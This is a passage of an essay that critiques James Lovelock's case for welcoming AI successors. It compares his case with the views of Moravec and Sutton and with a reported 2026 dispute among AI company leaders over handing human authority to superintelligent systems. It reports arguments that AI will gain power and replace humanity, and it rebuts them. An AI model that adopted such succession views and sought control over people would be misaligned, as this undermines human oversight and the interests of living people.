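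Lovelock may have meant only that the machines will arrange as much matter as possible to record and calculate things. But having more information does not necessarily mean understanding more. By the measure the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, a string of random letters carries about 4.7 bits per letter, while ordinary English carries only about one, because a reader can guess much of what comes next. A library of random letters would therefore hold more information than a library of science of the same size.

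The supposed objective also conflicts with Gaia's survival, because "all matter" includes forests and whales. Machines that took the objective literally would turn the Earth into processors, as Chivers feared. Lovelock needed to say where the conversion should stop, but he did not.

### Children of humanity

Lovelock's gentlest reason for welcoming the machines was that they will be our offspring, and good parents are pleased when their children surpass them. He also observed that people do not mourn the species they came from.

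Mind Matters' *Pioneer Environmentalist* objects that flies and mushrooms reproduce without thinking, whereas people invent machines by working out every detail. That description of invention fits steam engines better than artificial intelligence, because engineers only partly understand how the AI systems they train work. Today's systems also inherit more from people than Lovelock expected, because they learned from human writing. It is reasonable to call them children of human culture, even though they do not descend from human cells.

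Parents, however, raise their children before trusting them with anything important, while Lovelock thought that people could not decide what the machines would become. He ended the book with lines from Tennyson's "Ulysses" to console his readers. In the poem, the old king leaves his kingdom to a son whose patience and good sense he has had time to observe, but people have no such knowledge of machines that do not yet exist.

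The point about ancestors is weak too. People never knew any *Homo erectus*, so they do not mourn the species. The lack of mourning does not show that its disappearance was good, least of all for its last members.

### Evolution, justice and the freedom to refuse

In several of these arguments, Lovelock reasoned that evolution or the cosmos has a direction and that people should therefore be content. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected this kind of reasoning in 1893, arguing that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process, not imitating it. Evolution produced smallpox, and people were right to eradicate it.

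Lovelock could have dropped the appeal to evolution and said only that understanding is good and that more of it is better. This view is respectable, but his readers could then weigh understanding against freedom or fairness, and might reasonably decide against a handover.

Meehan Crist argued in the London Review of Books that Lovelock avoided such decisions by presenting history as nature at work. She called the book "locked into a Darwinian form of fatalism" and complained that this fatalism left no room for justice. She added that he never considered whether people might give up fossil fuels fast enough to save their civilisations.

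Her charge of fatalism is a little harsh on Lovelock's views about the climate, since he urged people to do what they could to cool the planet and thought they still had time. It is fairer on his views about succession, because he did not discuss who would own the first machines, who would gain from them, or whether the rest of humanity might refuse to build them.

Dorobantu worries that if many people came to share Lovelock's values and judged good by the spread of intelligence, they might value a person's life only as far as it contributed to that spread, and see anyone who resisted as wicked. He accepts that Lovelock did not intend this. The danger is still real, because a supposed cosmic purpose can make the interests of living people look trivial.

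Crist also offered a kinder reading, in which the book rejects nihilism. Lovelock was almost a hundred, believed that humanity was doomed sooner or later, and wanted something of it to last. Hoping for worthy successors makes sense for a species that is certain to die out, but people who might otherwise survive for millions of years have no such reason to give way to them early.

### The dispute of November 2026

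Lovelock passed over the possibility of refusing, which people who build AI have since argued about in public. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article of 25 November, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view often cite self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, it would be irrational to refuse control to an AI that prevented disasters better than anyone else.

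Leaders of rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk repeated his view that humans will become "like pet Labradors", which closely resembles Lovelock's comparison with dogs. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

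Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient than democracy. Axios stood by its report.

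Amodei's distinction shows that premise 8 is missing a step. Lovelock did not explain why the machines' greater knowledge should lead to their leadership of the planet. If machines understood the climate better than people do, that would be a good reason to take their advice, and perhaps to let them operate a sunshade, but it would not give them a right to rule.

### Moravec, Sutton and what ecology adds

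Other supporters of succession have argued for it without mentioning the climate. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent robots would take humanity's place. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes his description of them as our "own artificial progeny". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his remark that human genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" by producing such rivals. He thought people should welcome being replaced, and would eventually fade away like aged parents while their children explored the universe.

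Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (a method of training AI by trial and error), gave a more systematic argument in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks succession is inevitable for four reasons:

- No government or organisation controls what humanity as a whole does.
- Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
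- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last step is the least certain. Politicians control the atomic bomb, even though physicists designed it. This comparison might fail if a machine were far more intelligent than people, just as chimpanzees don't run a zoo despite their strength. Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that succession will happen, and Sutton said it could turn out badly.

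Sutton had a separate reason for welcoming succession. He argued that, from "the point of view of the universe", history has passed from dust to stars, then to planets and to life, and is now passing to beings designed by intelligent minds. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see these beings as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. The summary of one of his talks, in *The future of AI*, recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

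Patel replied that kinship is little reason to accept successors, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want a future generation of them in charge. He thought people should at least give the machines sound values, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, but said that change should be voluntary. If that applied to succession, people would have the right to refuse it.

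Unlike Moravec and Sutton, Lovelock argued that succession would benefit other living things, such as whales and forests, and this is the most distinctive part of his case. The writer Adam Kirsch, in a book reviewed in The New Atlantis under the title *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, describes a "revolt against humanity" that unites radical environmentalists with transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond their biological limits. Lovelock shared concerns with both groups but did not fully belong to either, since he loved technology and wanted humans to survive. Someone who cares nothing for the achievements of machines could still welcome them as better guardians of the living world than humans.

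Without help, most plants will probably die of heat or lack of carbon dioxide within two billion years. If machines shaded the Earth and kept forests alive beyond then, other species would have gained from succession, even though Lovelock expected organic life to end eventually.

But in the later stage that Lovelock described, the machines themselves end organic life when they remake the planet to suit themselves. He gave no date for this, but if it happened after a century, his shortest estimate for the length of the Novacene, other species would lose more than a billion years they could otherwise have had.

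The benefit also comes from the machines' abilities, which people might use without giving up control. They could direct AI systems to design a sunshade, restore forests or capture carbon dioxide. Lovelock's best answer would be that humans have been poor guardians of the Earth, and their emissions and deforestation support this. But machines with goals of their own have no record as guardians, and Lovelock himself forecast that they would eventually let the forests disappear.
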